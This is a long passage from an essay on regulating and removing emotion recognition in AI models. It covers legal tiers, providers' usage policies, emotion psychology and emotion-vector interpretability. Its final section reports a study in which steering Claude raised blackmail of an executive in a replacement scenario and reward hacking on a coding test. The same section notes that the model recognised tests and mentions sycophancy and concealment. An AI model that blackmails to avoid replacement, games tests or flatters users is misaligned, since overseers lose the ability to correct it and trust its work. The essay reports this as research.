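| Presumptive prohibition | An automated intervention that can override a person's actions or choices without valid consent; or a secret or coerced inference about a core attribute, used for a major decision or personalised manipulation | Stop, unless a narrow legal exception applies |

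A "core attribute" includes mental health, religious or political commitment, and intention, but not every momentary reaction. If a manager asks whether a worker sounded angry on a call, and the answer could lead to discipline, the request would belong in Tier 3. The presumptive prohibition probably wouldn't apply, even if the worker knew nothing about the request, because anger during one call is a momentary reaction. The scheme alone would therefore permit, with heavy safeguards, something that the EU forbids. Horiuchi intends the tiers as a minimum and would leave stricter laws in place.

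If the manager used a transcript, the scheme would protect the worker better than the EU ban does, because using a transcript would also lead to Tier 3. The scheme would be harsher on a secret burnout score used to decide promotions, which would be presumptively prohibited because mental health is a core attribute. An adult using a language app at home might need only Tier 1 protection. A child using the same app would probably need Tier 2 because of her age, and the app would move into Tier 3 if a school used its results for discipline or access to courses.

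Instead of regulating emotion recognition as a category, lawmakers could forbid specific harmful acts, such as covert manipulation or firing someone over an emotion score. Horiuchi calls this the most serious alternative and accepts that such rules should take priority wherever a legislature can define the harmful act directly. But he argues that an emotion score can be stored, passed on and combined with other records long before anyone uses it to make a decision, and that by then the person may be unable to find out how the system produced it. He would therefore require companies to record the system's task, calibration and intended setting from the start.

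A more practical objection is that companies would classify their own practices, and terms such as "substantial disadvantage" leave them plenty of room for interpretation. Horiuchi concedes that his thresholds are provisional and untested. There is no evidence yet that the scheme would reduce abuse.

It also leaves some room for removal. The provider of a general-purpose model would not have to validate every use of it, but the provider's duties would grow if it marketed emotion recognition, knew of a specific foreseeable deployment or controlled "a material mitigation". If a provider could remove emotion recognition from a workplace product cheaply and reliably, a regulator could count removal as a mitigation the provider controls.

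### What the usage policies forbid

Providers already restrict use by contract, and their terms differ more than one would expect given their shared legal background. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers of its AI services, and Meta's policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models.

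| Provider | Does it name emotion inference at work or in education? | Exceptions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, both | Medical or safety reasons; the company can also approve specific partners for some restricted uses | In effect since 20 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No, it bars emotion recognition in general | Medical or safety reasons; analysis that people have agreed to; consumer apps that users have opted into | In effect since 12 November 2026 |
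| Microsoft | No, it bars inference from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics in any setting | None in the clause itself | Version 2.0, 1 April 2025 |
| Google | No, it doesn't mention emotion | General exceptions, including for science, art and substantial public benefit | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
| Meta (Llama 4) | No, it doesn't mention emotion | Inferring private or sensitive information is allowed with a legal right to do so | April 2025 |

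The date for Anthropic comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas also lists OpenAI's clause in the OpenAI policy that took effect on 29 October 2025, so the clause is older than the current policy.

OpenAI's wording is the closest to the EU ban, but it isn't limited to biometric data. A manager who pastes a transcript into ChatGPT and asks how the worker felt may therefore break OpenAI's terms even if the Commission would regard the request as lawful. The restriction also applies to customers outside the EU. In its help page on the Act, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*, OpenAI mentions its own technical safeguards but says it also expects customers to obey the law.

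Anthropic's rule covers more settings than the EU ban. The ban permits a call centre to track its customers' anger, but doing so with Anthropic's models would generally require the callers' agreement. This exception for consent could cause trouble at work, where an employer might rely on a form that staff had little choice but to sign. The form would not help an employer covered by the EU ban, because the ban has no exception for consent and Anthropic separately forbids illegal uses. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to review any AI recommendation used to evaluate or discipline a worker, and the worker must know that AI was involved.

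Microsoft's clause could block some lawful work. Read literally, it would stop a manufacturer from using the company's models in a certified medical device that analyses emotion in a patient's voice. It probably doesn't cover the content of written text, since its examples are facial expressions, facial movements and speech patterns. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* already included the restriction in July 2024.

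Google relies on broader rules. It forbids customers to break the law, to monitor people without their consent, to use biometrics without legally required consent, and to automate harmful employment decisions without human supervision. An employer that violates the EU ban therefore also violates Google's policy. An employer in a country without such a ban might comply by getting its staff's consent. The policy was still dated 2024 when ConductAtlas last captured it, on 21 October 2026. The separate acceptable use policy of Google Cloud, the company's business computing service, doesn't mention emotion inference either. In its product menu, Google Cloud advertises image models that "detect emotion, text, and more".

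These differences weaken the claim that usage rules adapt well to context. Microsoft forbids some uses that the law permits, and Google leaves its customers to work out which uses are illegal. But a provider can correct a badly drafted rule without retraining anything. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) banned emotion recognition without a medical or safety exception, which the company has since added. If Anthropic had removed the ability from its models instead, it would have had to restore it before any medical customer could benefit. Rules that are easy to change are useful while the meaning of "biometric data" in the EU ban is disputed. Workers have less reason to welcome them, because a provider can loosen a rule as easily as correct it, and a policy protects nobody if the provider doesn't enforce it.

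### Work that depends on understanding feelings

Many requests to a general-purpose model require some understanding of emotion, even when they don't ask the model to identify one. Someone might write, "Dad's funeral is on Thursday, can you help me move my interview?" A good reply takes the grief into account and drafts a short, considerate message to the employer. A model that could no longer connect a funeral with grief might draft a cheerful message instead.

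Summaries have the same problem. A tenant who writes "Third week without heating, thanks so much" is being sarcastic, and a summary that reports thanks would mislead the landlord. In a workplace grievance, the feeling may be the main point. If an employee writes that she is scared to work a shift with a colleague, the human resources officer who reads the summary needs to know that.

The grievance also shows how hard it can be to write a precise usage rule. A summary that says she reports being scared repeats a feeling she has stated, which is safer than inferring one she has kept to herself. If the officer then asks whether she is really angry, the model has to infer an emotion, which OpenAI's policy would forbid without a medical or safety reason. Both requests use the same ability to understand emotional language, so removing it to prevent the inference would also make the summary worse.

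Some accessibility tools also analyze voices and faces. Captions for deaf viewers often indicate that a speaker is laughing or being sarcastic, because the words alone may mislead. A blind person in a video meeting might want to know that a colleague is frowning. Software can report the frown without interpreting it, but an autistic employee may need help understanding what it means.

New York and California require operators of AI companions to respond to users' distress. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer them to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service,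 such as a hotline. From July 2027, the California law also requires operators to report each year how many referrals they made.

Both laws are about what users express, which for most chatbots means typed words. An operator can usually comply without analysing anyone's face or tone of voice, so the laws are a weak argument for keeping a model's ability to recognise emotion in audio or video. They are a better argument against erasing its understanding of emotional language. Recognising suicidal thoughts isn't the same as assigning an emotion, but a model that no longer understands despair could miss such thoughts in a user who writes only "everyone would be better off without me".

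The laws also exempt many workplace tools. New York's definition excludes systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, and California's excludes bots used only for a business's operational purposes. An employer could give its staff an assistant with less ability to recognise emotions without breaking either law. That may still be unwise, because an employee in crisis may turn to whatever assistant is open.

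### Keeping the ability in specialised systems

Supporters of removal can accept most of these examples but reply that no single product needs to serve them all. A certified medical device, a captioning tool or a companion chatbot could keep emotion recognition, while a meeting transcriber sold to employers or a homework platform sold to schools could lose it. The provider would then decide based on the product's market, which it knows, rather than the circumstances of each request, which it often doesn't know.

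Providers already sort customers in similar ways. Anthropic lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes. Microsoft limits some services to approved customers, and OpenAI can approve partners for uses it otherwise forbids. These arrangements show that a provider can check who a customer is before granting access. They mostly change what a customer may do or what a safeguard blocks, so they don't show that a company can remove an ability from a model.

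The reply works well for medical devices, and reasonably well for schools that buy their own edition of a product. It is less convincing for call centres. A business that lawfully monitors its customers' anger needs a system that can detect anger, and the employee's voice is on the same call. The supplier would have to separate the two speakers and keep the employee's voice out of the emotion analysis, or rely on the employer's promise not to look at the employee's results.

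Selling separate products also requires a rule about who may buy them. An employer that cannot get an emotion score from its workplace assistant could try the consumer version, or buy the specialised system and misstate how it plans to use it. Providers would still need usage policies to stop this, though they would have far fewer customers to check if only the specialised systems could recognise emotions.

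## Whether emotions are distinct enough to define a target

To take emotion recognition out of a model, an engineer first has to decide what counts as an emotion. The job would be easiest if anger, for example, were a distinct state with its own expression and its own pattern in the body, because the engineer could look for whatever in the model responds to those signs. If "anger" is instead a word people use for many different states, the engineer has to work from how people use the word.

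Psychologists have debated whether emotions are distinct for about a century. According to basic emotion theory, a few emotions are evolved, distinct states with characteristic expressions and bodily responses. According to constructed emotion theory, the brain makes each instance of emotion from general ingredients, using learned concepts and context. Both sides accept that people get angry, but they disagree about what episodes of anger have in common.

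### Ekman's case for basic emotions

The American psychologist Paul Ekman once believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences among emotions, and that people learn from their culture what a facial expression means. He changed his mind after he and others found expressions that appeared to be universal. Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, proposed nine characteristics of basic emotions:

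- Each emotion has a distinctive signal, usually a facial expression, that people share across cultures.
- Other primates show something comparable.
- Each emotion has its own physiology. In anger, for example, more blood goes to the hands.
- Each emotion has a typical kind of trigger, such as the loss of someone important for sadness.
- Expressions and bodily changes occur together.
- The emotion starts quickly, sometimes before the person notices.
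- It usually lasts for seconds.
- The person appraises the situation automatically.
- The person doesn't choose to have the emotion.

Only three of the nine characteristics distinguish one emotion from another: the signal, the physiology and the trigger. The other six separate emotions from moods, personality traits and similar states.

Ekman treated each basic emotion as a family. The anger family has more than 60 facial expressions. They vary with factors such as whether the person is controlling or faking the anger, but all share lowered brows, a raised upper eyelid and tightened lips. He thought that every instance of an emotion has a common core like this, and that the boundaries between families are not fuzzy. If he was right, anger would be an unusually clear target for removal.

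He called the article "more of a research agenda than a theory". He thought the evidence from faces was firm for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust, but weaker for surprise and contempt. He had found distinct bodily patterns for anger, fear and disgust, and perhaps for sadness, but none for enjoyment or surprise. Amusement, relief, pride and contentment all seemed to produce the same smile. He did not treat any of the nine characteristics as essential. He wrote that an observer could most safely infer an emotion when several responses changed together and quickly, for instance in the face, voice and body, which is much more evidence than a manager gets from one frame of a video call.

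Ekman's list would also be a poor guide to which emotions the law covers. The EU's examples include embarrassment and amusement, but in 1992 Ekman considered embarrassment only a candidate for the list, and amusement a form of enjoyment. He counted irritability that lasts for hours or days as a mood rather than an emotion. An engineer who removed only Ekman's basic emotions might therefore leave a system able to detect lasting irritability in a worker.

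### Expressions in six million videos

Later supporters of the theory have considered emotions beyond Ekman's list and signals other than facial expressions. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also consider the voice, gaze, head movements and touch.

The largest study in this tradition, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020), is still about faces. It examined 6 million videos from 144 countries. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India first labeled the expressions in 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long. The researchers used these labels to train a neural network to classify expressions. A second network identified the situation,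 such as a wedding or a fireworks display, in each of 3 million videos, and the researchers calculated which expressions went with which situations.

The second network might have used people's faces as a clue to the situation, which would have made the result circular. To rule this out, the team repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos and identified the situation only from titles and descriptions (Cowen and Prasad, 2021, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*). The associations were slightly weaker but similar. All 16 types of expression had distinct associations with situations, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world. For example, expressions labelled "awe" were more common in videos of fireworks, and those labelled "triumph" were more common in videos of sporting events.

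This is good evidence that people in different countries make similar faces in similar situations. It doesn't show what anyone felt, and Cowen told Scientific American that his team wasn't claiming to infer that. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known critic of basic emotion theory, objected that all the raters came from one culture and had to use emotion words such as "anger" instead of descriptions such as "scowl". Cowen and Prasad confirm that the raters received no training, examples or definitions, because the team wanted to know how an average person would perceive each expression. The raters made 273,599 ratings, so at least half of the clips had only one, and there is no way to tell whether a second rater would have agreed with it.

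A later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, came closer to testing feelings. Its participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported what they felt, while researchers recorded 45,231 facial reactions. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. But individual experiences differed greatly, and a pattern across thousands of reactions may reveal little about what a particular employee feels in a meeting.

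Other researchers have looked for the expressions of particular emotions. *More than just smiling* tested 22 positive emotions and found 13 patterns of facial behaviour specific to a single emotion or a pair. Gratitude and relief shared a pattern, and five emotions, including admiration, had none. In *The expression of awe*, people from five cultures shared 63% of the elements of their awe expressions. These studies support the view that people's expressions are partly shared, but they also make removal harder for engineers, because the list of emotions to remove grows from six to more than twenty and some have no facial pattern of their own.

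### Barrett, Russell and constructed emotions

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it exists in nature however people classify things, as gold does. In 2006 Barrett argued that the evidence was against emotions being natural kinds. If anger were a natural kind, a person's face, body and behaviour should change together in anger, and differently than they do in fear. She argued that measurements had mostly not shown such patterns.

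By 2017 she had developed the theory of constructed emotion as an alternative. In this theory, the brain uses concepts learned from past experience to predict and interpret sensations from the body, such as a racing heart. Before a job interview, a racing heart might become part of fear for one person and excitement for another. On this view, episodes of "anger" can be very different, and their similarity comes from how people have learned to group them.

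The psychologist James Russell called one of the general ingredients core affect. It is a simple feeling that combines valence (how pleasant it is) with arousal (how activated the person feels). Core affect is always present, and it becomes part of an emotional episode when the person connects it with a cause and interprets it. A worker whose core affect is unpleasant and highly activated might be angry at a colleague, afraid of losing the job, or in need of the toilet.

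Bodily measurements fit the two dimensions of valence and arousal fairly well. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that heart rate and facial muscle activity tend to follow valence, while sweating and pupil size tend to follow arousal. Researchers have found it much harder to identify separate bodily patterns for anger, fear and sadness.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough search for bodily "fingerprints" of emotion. It combined 202 studies that induced emotions in healthy adults, for example with films or imagined scenes, and measured the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, breathing and sweating. If each emotion has a fingerprint, instances of anger should resemble one another and differ from instances of fear. If an emotion is instead a "population" of varied instances,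 the body's response should depend on what the person is doing, so shouting in anger and freezing in anger would produce different patterns.

Inducing emotions clearly affected people's bodies, with average increases in 59.4% of the measures across emotions. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, even when the researchers used a statistical classifier to search for combinations of measures that would do so. Results for the same emotion also varied considerably between studies, and the method of inducing it explained little of the variation.

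Supporters of basic emotions, such as the psychologist Robert Levenson, reply that laboratory methods may be too weak to produce the full response. A film clip is unlikely to make someone as angry as an unfair dismissal would. Similar results from films and imagined scenes don't settle this, because both may be too weak. Still, until researchers measure such fingerprints, supporters cannot count them as evidence for the theory, and engineers cannot use them to define a target.

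Brain studies have had similar difficulty. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* notes that scientists have searched without success for a single region behind each emotion, such as the amygdala for fear, and looks instead for patterns spread across several brain systems. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes an analysis in which every area that one emotion activated also responded to at least one other. Researchers have found distributed patterns that separate emotions within a study, but Barrett and her co-authors argue that these patterns differ between studies.

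None of this makes emotions unreal. In *Variation is the norm*, a note to her 2017 book, Barrett rejects the ideas that emotions are an illusion and that bodily responses are random.

### How often faces match feelings

Employers are more likely to have video of a worker's face than a record of blood flow to the hands. The main review of the evidence on faces, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), assesses the reliability and specificity of the supposed expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if people usually scowl when angry, and a specific one if they rarely scowl otherwise.

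An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose a system observes workers at 2,000 moments, and they are angry in 100 of them. They scowl in 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. That makes 30 scowls from anger and 95 from other causes, such as concentration, confusion or bad eyesight. If the system labels every scowl as anger, 76% of those labels will be wrong, even though workers scowl six times as often when they are angry. Nobody can do this calculation with reliable real figures, because most of the studies in the review did not report how often an expression occurs without the emotion.

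Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of how often the expected expression accompanies an emotion. In studies that looked for the full expression, it appeared in an average of 13% of cases. The average rose to 23% when they also counted partial expressions. The average correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. Barrett and colleagues treat reliability below 20% as no support for the idea of a dependable expression, and 20% to 40% as weak support.

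A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. The association is up to one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects in personality and social psychology. The reply also criticises Durán and Fernández-Dols for leaving out studies that compare the same person at different moments and for excluding amusement from their main analysis of happiness.

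*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* gives some support to the point about studying the same person. The study followed tennis players through competitive matches. Within individual players, the correlation between felt and expressed emotion was 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. When two independent coders judged the expressions after won points, the odds of a visible positive expression nearly doubled with each step up in the player's reported feeling. But the study compared positive with negative emotions, so it is better evidence that valence can be read from a face than that anger or fear can.

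Both sides of the dispute can be right about the numbers. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in psychology, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation in intensity. That may be enough to establish a scientific link but far too little to justify disciplining somebody. Ekman's side also rejects some views that critics attribute to it. In a public reply to Barrett on the Paul Ekman Group's website, Ekman and Keltner point out that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions.

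The setting can also affect a person's expression more than the feeling does. Many psychologists regard the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips, as the sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interaction with an audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. A customer service worker who smiles at every caller may be an everyday example of the same effect.

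Acted expressions, which developers often use to test AI, may not define a clear target. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People who pose an emotion without such a scenario tend to produce the stereotypical expression more consistently than when they feel the emotion. A system can therefore score well on posed faces but much worse on employees' faces.

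### Narrower kinds

The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Andrea Scarantino take a middle position. Griffiths argued in the 1990s that the word "emotion" groups together different things, including quick automatic reactions that humans share with other animals and slower states, such as guilt, that involve complex thought. He and Scarantino later argued that everyday words such as "anger" and "fear" may not name natural kinds either, although the categories they name could contain narrower ones. For example, the sudden fear of a snake underfoot might depend on an evolved mechanism that plays little part in the fear of losing a job.

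Jewellers use the word "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, each of which is a natural kind. On the middle position, the word "anger" could similarly cover several kinds of anger, and Siegel and colleagues could have failed to find a fingerprint for anger because their studies mixed those kinds together.

Ekman's view is closer to this than the public dispute suggests. He wrote that there was no reason to expect ordinary language to match the basic emotions perfectly, and he treated grief and jealousy as more complex "emotional plots". *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a review of Barrett's book, argues that the two disagree much less than they think. Van Heijst and colleagues (2023) compared the theories and found that basic emotion theorists concentrate on emotion, while Barrett's theory puts more weight on feeling. Some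 of the evidence each side uses against the other may therefore concern a different subject.

The middle position may be the most plausible of the three, but it helps little with removal. Employers want to know about frustration, boredom and low morale, which are everyday categories. If an engineer removed a model's grasp of some narrow kind of emotion, such as the instant reaction to a physical threat, the model could still recognize almost everything a manager might ask about.

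### Mechanisms, concepts and labels

Anger could be a coherent category in three senses. Instances of anger might share a biological mechanism. People might share a concept of anger, so they know what the word means and when it applies. Or annotators, the people who label data for AI systems, might consistently label the same recordings "angry". Any of these can be true when another is false. For example, most people share a concept of a weed, although no biological trait separates weeds from other plants. Two gardeners who share that concept may still disagree about whether a particular plant is a weed.

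The evidence for shared concepts is better than the evidence for a shared mechanism, which is weak or disputed. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* studied six countries and four languages. Expressions linked with 12 concepts, including anger, boredom, joy and sadness, had matching meanings in all six countries. For another four concepts, the meanings matched closely but not exactly. For five more, including disappointment and interest, the pattern was consistent but not statistically significant in Ethiopia.

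The overlap is smaller outside large, connected societies. Barrett and colleagues report that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat to attack. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. In one of its tasks, the Hadza reliably picked the expected face only when the alternatives differed in valence.

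How consistently people label facial expressions depends heavily on the task. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports about 80% consistency for a standard set of photographs with ten examples of each of six emotions. According to Lisa Feldman Barrett, Westerners who match posed faces with a list of emotion words choose the expected word about 85% of the time. The other figures below come from the 2019 review.

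| Who judged | Task | Share who gave the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 227 adults aged 20 to 70 | Recognise six emotions in a standard set of photographs | About 80% |
| Westerners, in many studies | Choose from a list of words for posed faces | About 85% |
| 34 US students | Choose one of six words for poses by nine Fore people from Papua New Guinea | 73% for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger, 46% for disgust, 27% for surprise, 18% for fear |
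| Hadza participants | Describe posed faces in their own words | 65% for a scowl as anger, 44% for a smile as happiness |

All these figures measure agreement with an expected answer. Psychologists often call this accuracy, even though the people in the photographs may not have felt the emotion. Barrett and colleagues argue that no objective measurement can establish that a person is angry. Researchers rely instead on the person's own report, an observer's opinion or an assumption that a certain event makes people angry. Each of these involves human judgement, so even the best test of an emotion recognition system compares its output with human judgement.

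Giving annotators a fixed list of answers can also create agreement. Annotators who must choose from happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise have to give a scowl one of those labels. When experimenters have offered other choices and told a matching story, people have described scowling faces as "determined" or "puzzled". Recent experience also changes how people label faces. In one experiment in the 2019 review, people sorted faces that ranged from neutral to scowling into "calm" and "upset". Those who saw more scowls needed a stronger scowl before they called a face upset. An annotator who spends a week on recordings of complaints might similarly become less likely to label a voice as angry.

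A model trained on such labels can learn to reproduce them well. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* explains that scientists who use this kind of training start with the emotion categories and then choose films or stories that separate them as clearly as possible. A program that can sort the resulting data into those categories has learned a distinction the researchers supplied, which doesn't prove that the brain or body makes the same distinction.

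### Which kind of coherence removal needs

Removing emotion recognition from a model doesn't require all cases of an emotion to share a biological mechanism. A general-purpose model can learn the human concept of anger from people's words, recordings and labels, whether or not such a mechanism exists. But an engineer needs examples that people label fairly consistently, both to find the relevant part of the model and to test whether the removal worked. If annotators disagree about a fifth of the examples, the engineer will have trouble distinguishing a model that has kept some of the ability from one that makes the same choices as a dissenting annotator.

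A shared concept also matters, because a label alone is too easy to replace. If a model can no longer call workers "angry" but can still call them "irate" or give them a hostility score, a manager can use its output just as before. To catch these substitutes, the engineer needs to know what people mean by anger and which other descriptions would serve the same purpose.

Some forms of removal require no theory of emotion. For example, a company that passes on a transcript without the audio only has to know that the voice is missing.

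It can make sense to prohibit or remove a category even if people constructed it. Laws already regulate money, marriage and employment, which exist because people recognise them, and courts can decide whether a remark was an insult without a biological test for insults. On the constructionist view of emotions that Siegel and colleagues describe, people collectively decide what belongs to a category, and they do so for a purpose. Lawmakers can therefore define emotion recognition for the purpose of protecting workers, and include boredom or embarrassment even if neither is a basic emotion.

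An unclear boundary around what counts as emotion is a bigger problem for removal than for a legal rule. A court can look at a doubtful case, such as a report that an employee seems "disengaged", and ask how the employer used the report. An engineer has to draw the boundary in advance, usually from examples in a few languages. If the boundary is too narrow, the model will keep many useful substitutes for emotion words. If it is too wide, the model may lose the ability to describe pain, tiredness or concentration, even though such descriptions either fall outside the EU ban or have innocent uses.

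Valence and arousal are the most difficult part of the boundary. If an engineer removed every named emotion but left these two dimensions, the model could still report that a worker's voice expressed an unpleasant, highly activated feeling while a supervisor was talking. The manager could easily supply the word "angry". If Russell is right about core affect, the named emotions share these dimensions, so a target that consists only of named emotions leaves out what they have in common. Including valence would make the removal more complete, but it could also impair the model's use of ordinary language, much of which expresses whether something is good or bad for someone.

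### Systems that assign emotions without detecting them

Barrett and colleagues argue that commercial "emotion recognition" detects facial movements, and that no one can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. The EU cites similar doubts about reliability among the reasons for its ban. If the critics are right, a system that reads faces in isolation may have no ability to recognise emotions that could be removed, but it can still label an employee "angry".

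Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* gives the example of a person with a furrowed brow and squinting eyes who looks angry but is trying to read a menu without glasses. At work, software that misread a similar squint at a spreadsheet could lower an employee's score for attitude. Such errors may also affect some groups more than others. Nazanin Andalibi, who studies emotion AI at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that some algorithms associate negative emotions with Black faces however much the person smiles.

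Removal therefore needs to stop a system from assigning emotions to people, whether or not it assigns them accurately. This changes how an engineer should test it. A system might sort voices into "calm" and "angry" and be right 80% of the time for each, so that it calls 20 of 100 calm workers angry. If the engineer then erases the model's information about emotion, accuracy for each falls to 50%, the level of guessing. The usual measure would count this as complete removal, but if the system still has to choose one of the two labels, it now calls 50 of the 100 calm workers angry. GPT-4o did something similar in the workplace tests described earlier, where it labelled angry recordings no better than chance but kept giving answers.

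A better test than accuracy would count how often the system gives a real person an emotion label, an emotion score or an obvious substitute for either. A fall in accuracy would still help workers who want to keep their feelings private, because a random label reveals nothing about them, but it wouldn't help workers who lose a promotion because of such a label.

The constructionist view also doesn't imply that emotion recognition will always fail. Barrett and colleagues suggest that researchers could learn an individual's expressions by measuring the face, body and surroundings together across many situations. An employer that records its staff all day would be unusually well placed to collect such data. Basic emotion theorists have their own reasons to expect progress, because they look for signals in several channels at once.

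The engineer can therefore define the target before psychologists agree, as long as the target is the act of assigning an emotion to a person. But as the workplace grievance example showed, a model uses the same understanding of emotion for harmless tasks. The engineer would have to stop the model from inferring a real person's emotion from evidence about them, without removing its knowledge of what emotion words mean.

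## How AI models represent emotions and what deleting those directions does

Researchers have found directions inside AI models that correspond to emotions such as anger and fear, and they can change what a model writes by increasing its activity along those directions. When one team deleted six of them from a model that reads images, the model became worse at naming the emotions in faces but still named about four in five correctly.

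### How to extract an emotion vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. These numbers are the model's internal activity. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. It also accepts images, which it turns into tokens that each cover a small patch.

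An emotion vector is a direction in this internal activity that corresponds to an emotion concept. The usual way to find one has four steps:

1. Give the model many examples of each emotion and record its activity at one layer.
2. Average the activity for each emotion e, which gives μ_e.
3. Subtract the mean of all these averages, μ̄, to cancel whatever the examples have in common, such as being short stories in English.
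4. Divide the result by its length, so that every vector has length 1.

The vector for an emotion e is v_e = (μ_e − μ̄) / ‖μ_e − μ̄‖, where μ_e is the model's average activity for that emotion and μ̄ is the mean of those averages across all emotions. Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (6, 2) for anger, (2, 2) for sadness and (4, 8) for happiness. The overall mean is (4, 4). Subtracting it from the anger average leaves (2, −2), and dividing by the length, about 2.83, gives an anger vector of about (0.71, −0.71).

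Researchers can use the vector v to measure how far the model's activity on a new text points along it, or add a multiple of it to the activity while the model runs, which is called steering. They can also delete it by subtracting the part of the activity h that lies along v, which leaves h − (h·v)v. In the toy model, deleting the anger vector from an activity of (5, 1) leaves (3, 3), which has no component in the direction of anger.

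### Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Anthropic examined its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the most detailed study of emotion vectors in a commercial model, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt the emotion but the story never named it. They then followed the four steps, but also found the directions in which Claude's activity varied most on neutral dialogues and took these out of the vectors to remove influences unrelated to emotion.

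The vectors respond to a text's meaning as well as its words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt really great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When only the dose was changed, the "terrified" vector was more active in the later layers at 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, than at 1,000. The user sounded cheerful in both versions, so the vector can't have been measuring how the user felt. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these vectors track whichever emotion is most relevant to the words that come next, and don't by themselves store a lasting record of anyone's mood.

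The arrangement of the vectors resembles the psychologists' dimensions of valence and arousal. The direction along which the vectors differed most accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The next accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The researchers weren't surprised by this resemblance, since Claude learned from human writing. For the same reason, the resemblance can't settle the dispute about whether emotions are distinct states in people.

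The causal tests matter more for removal. The researchers first had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a vector closely matched how strongly that vector had correlated with Claude's preferences before steering (r = 0.85).

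They then steered Claude during tests of misconduct. In one, Claude played an email assistant that discovered it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for this test because the final version was too good at recognising the scenario as a test. In another, Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible. It could admit failure or write code that exploited a pattern in the test lists, which researchers call reward hacking. They set the steering strength to 5% of the typical size of the activity.

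| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Exploited the coding test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Claude's writing sometimes stayed composed, with no trace of desperation, while the "desperate" vector pushed it towards cheating on the coding test. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude agree too readily with users' false beliefs, and subtracting any of them made it harsher with them.

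Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply that Claude feels anything. Claude uses emotion vectors to make sense of the people it reads about, and the vectors also influence its own actions. Deleting them to protect a worker could therefore change how the model behaves towards everyone.

The steering results don't show how deleting these directions would change Claude's behaviour. Subtracting "desperate" made Claude behave better and subtracting "calm" made it behave worse, so deleting both might do either. Steering also differs from deletion because it adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the model is reading, and can push the activity well beyond its normal range, whereas deletion sets the component along the direction to zero. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model with all its negative emotion representations suppressed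 might fail to recognise or respond to a situation that warrants concern. They add that training a model not to express emotions might leave the representations in place and teach it to conceal them.

### Whose emotion a vector represents
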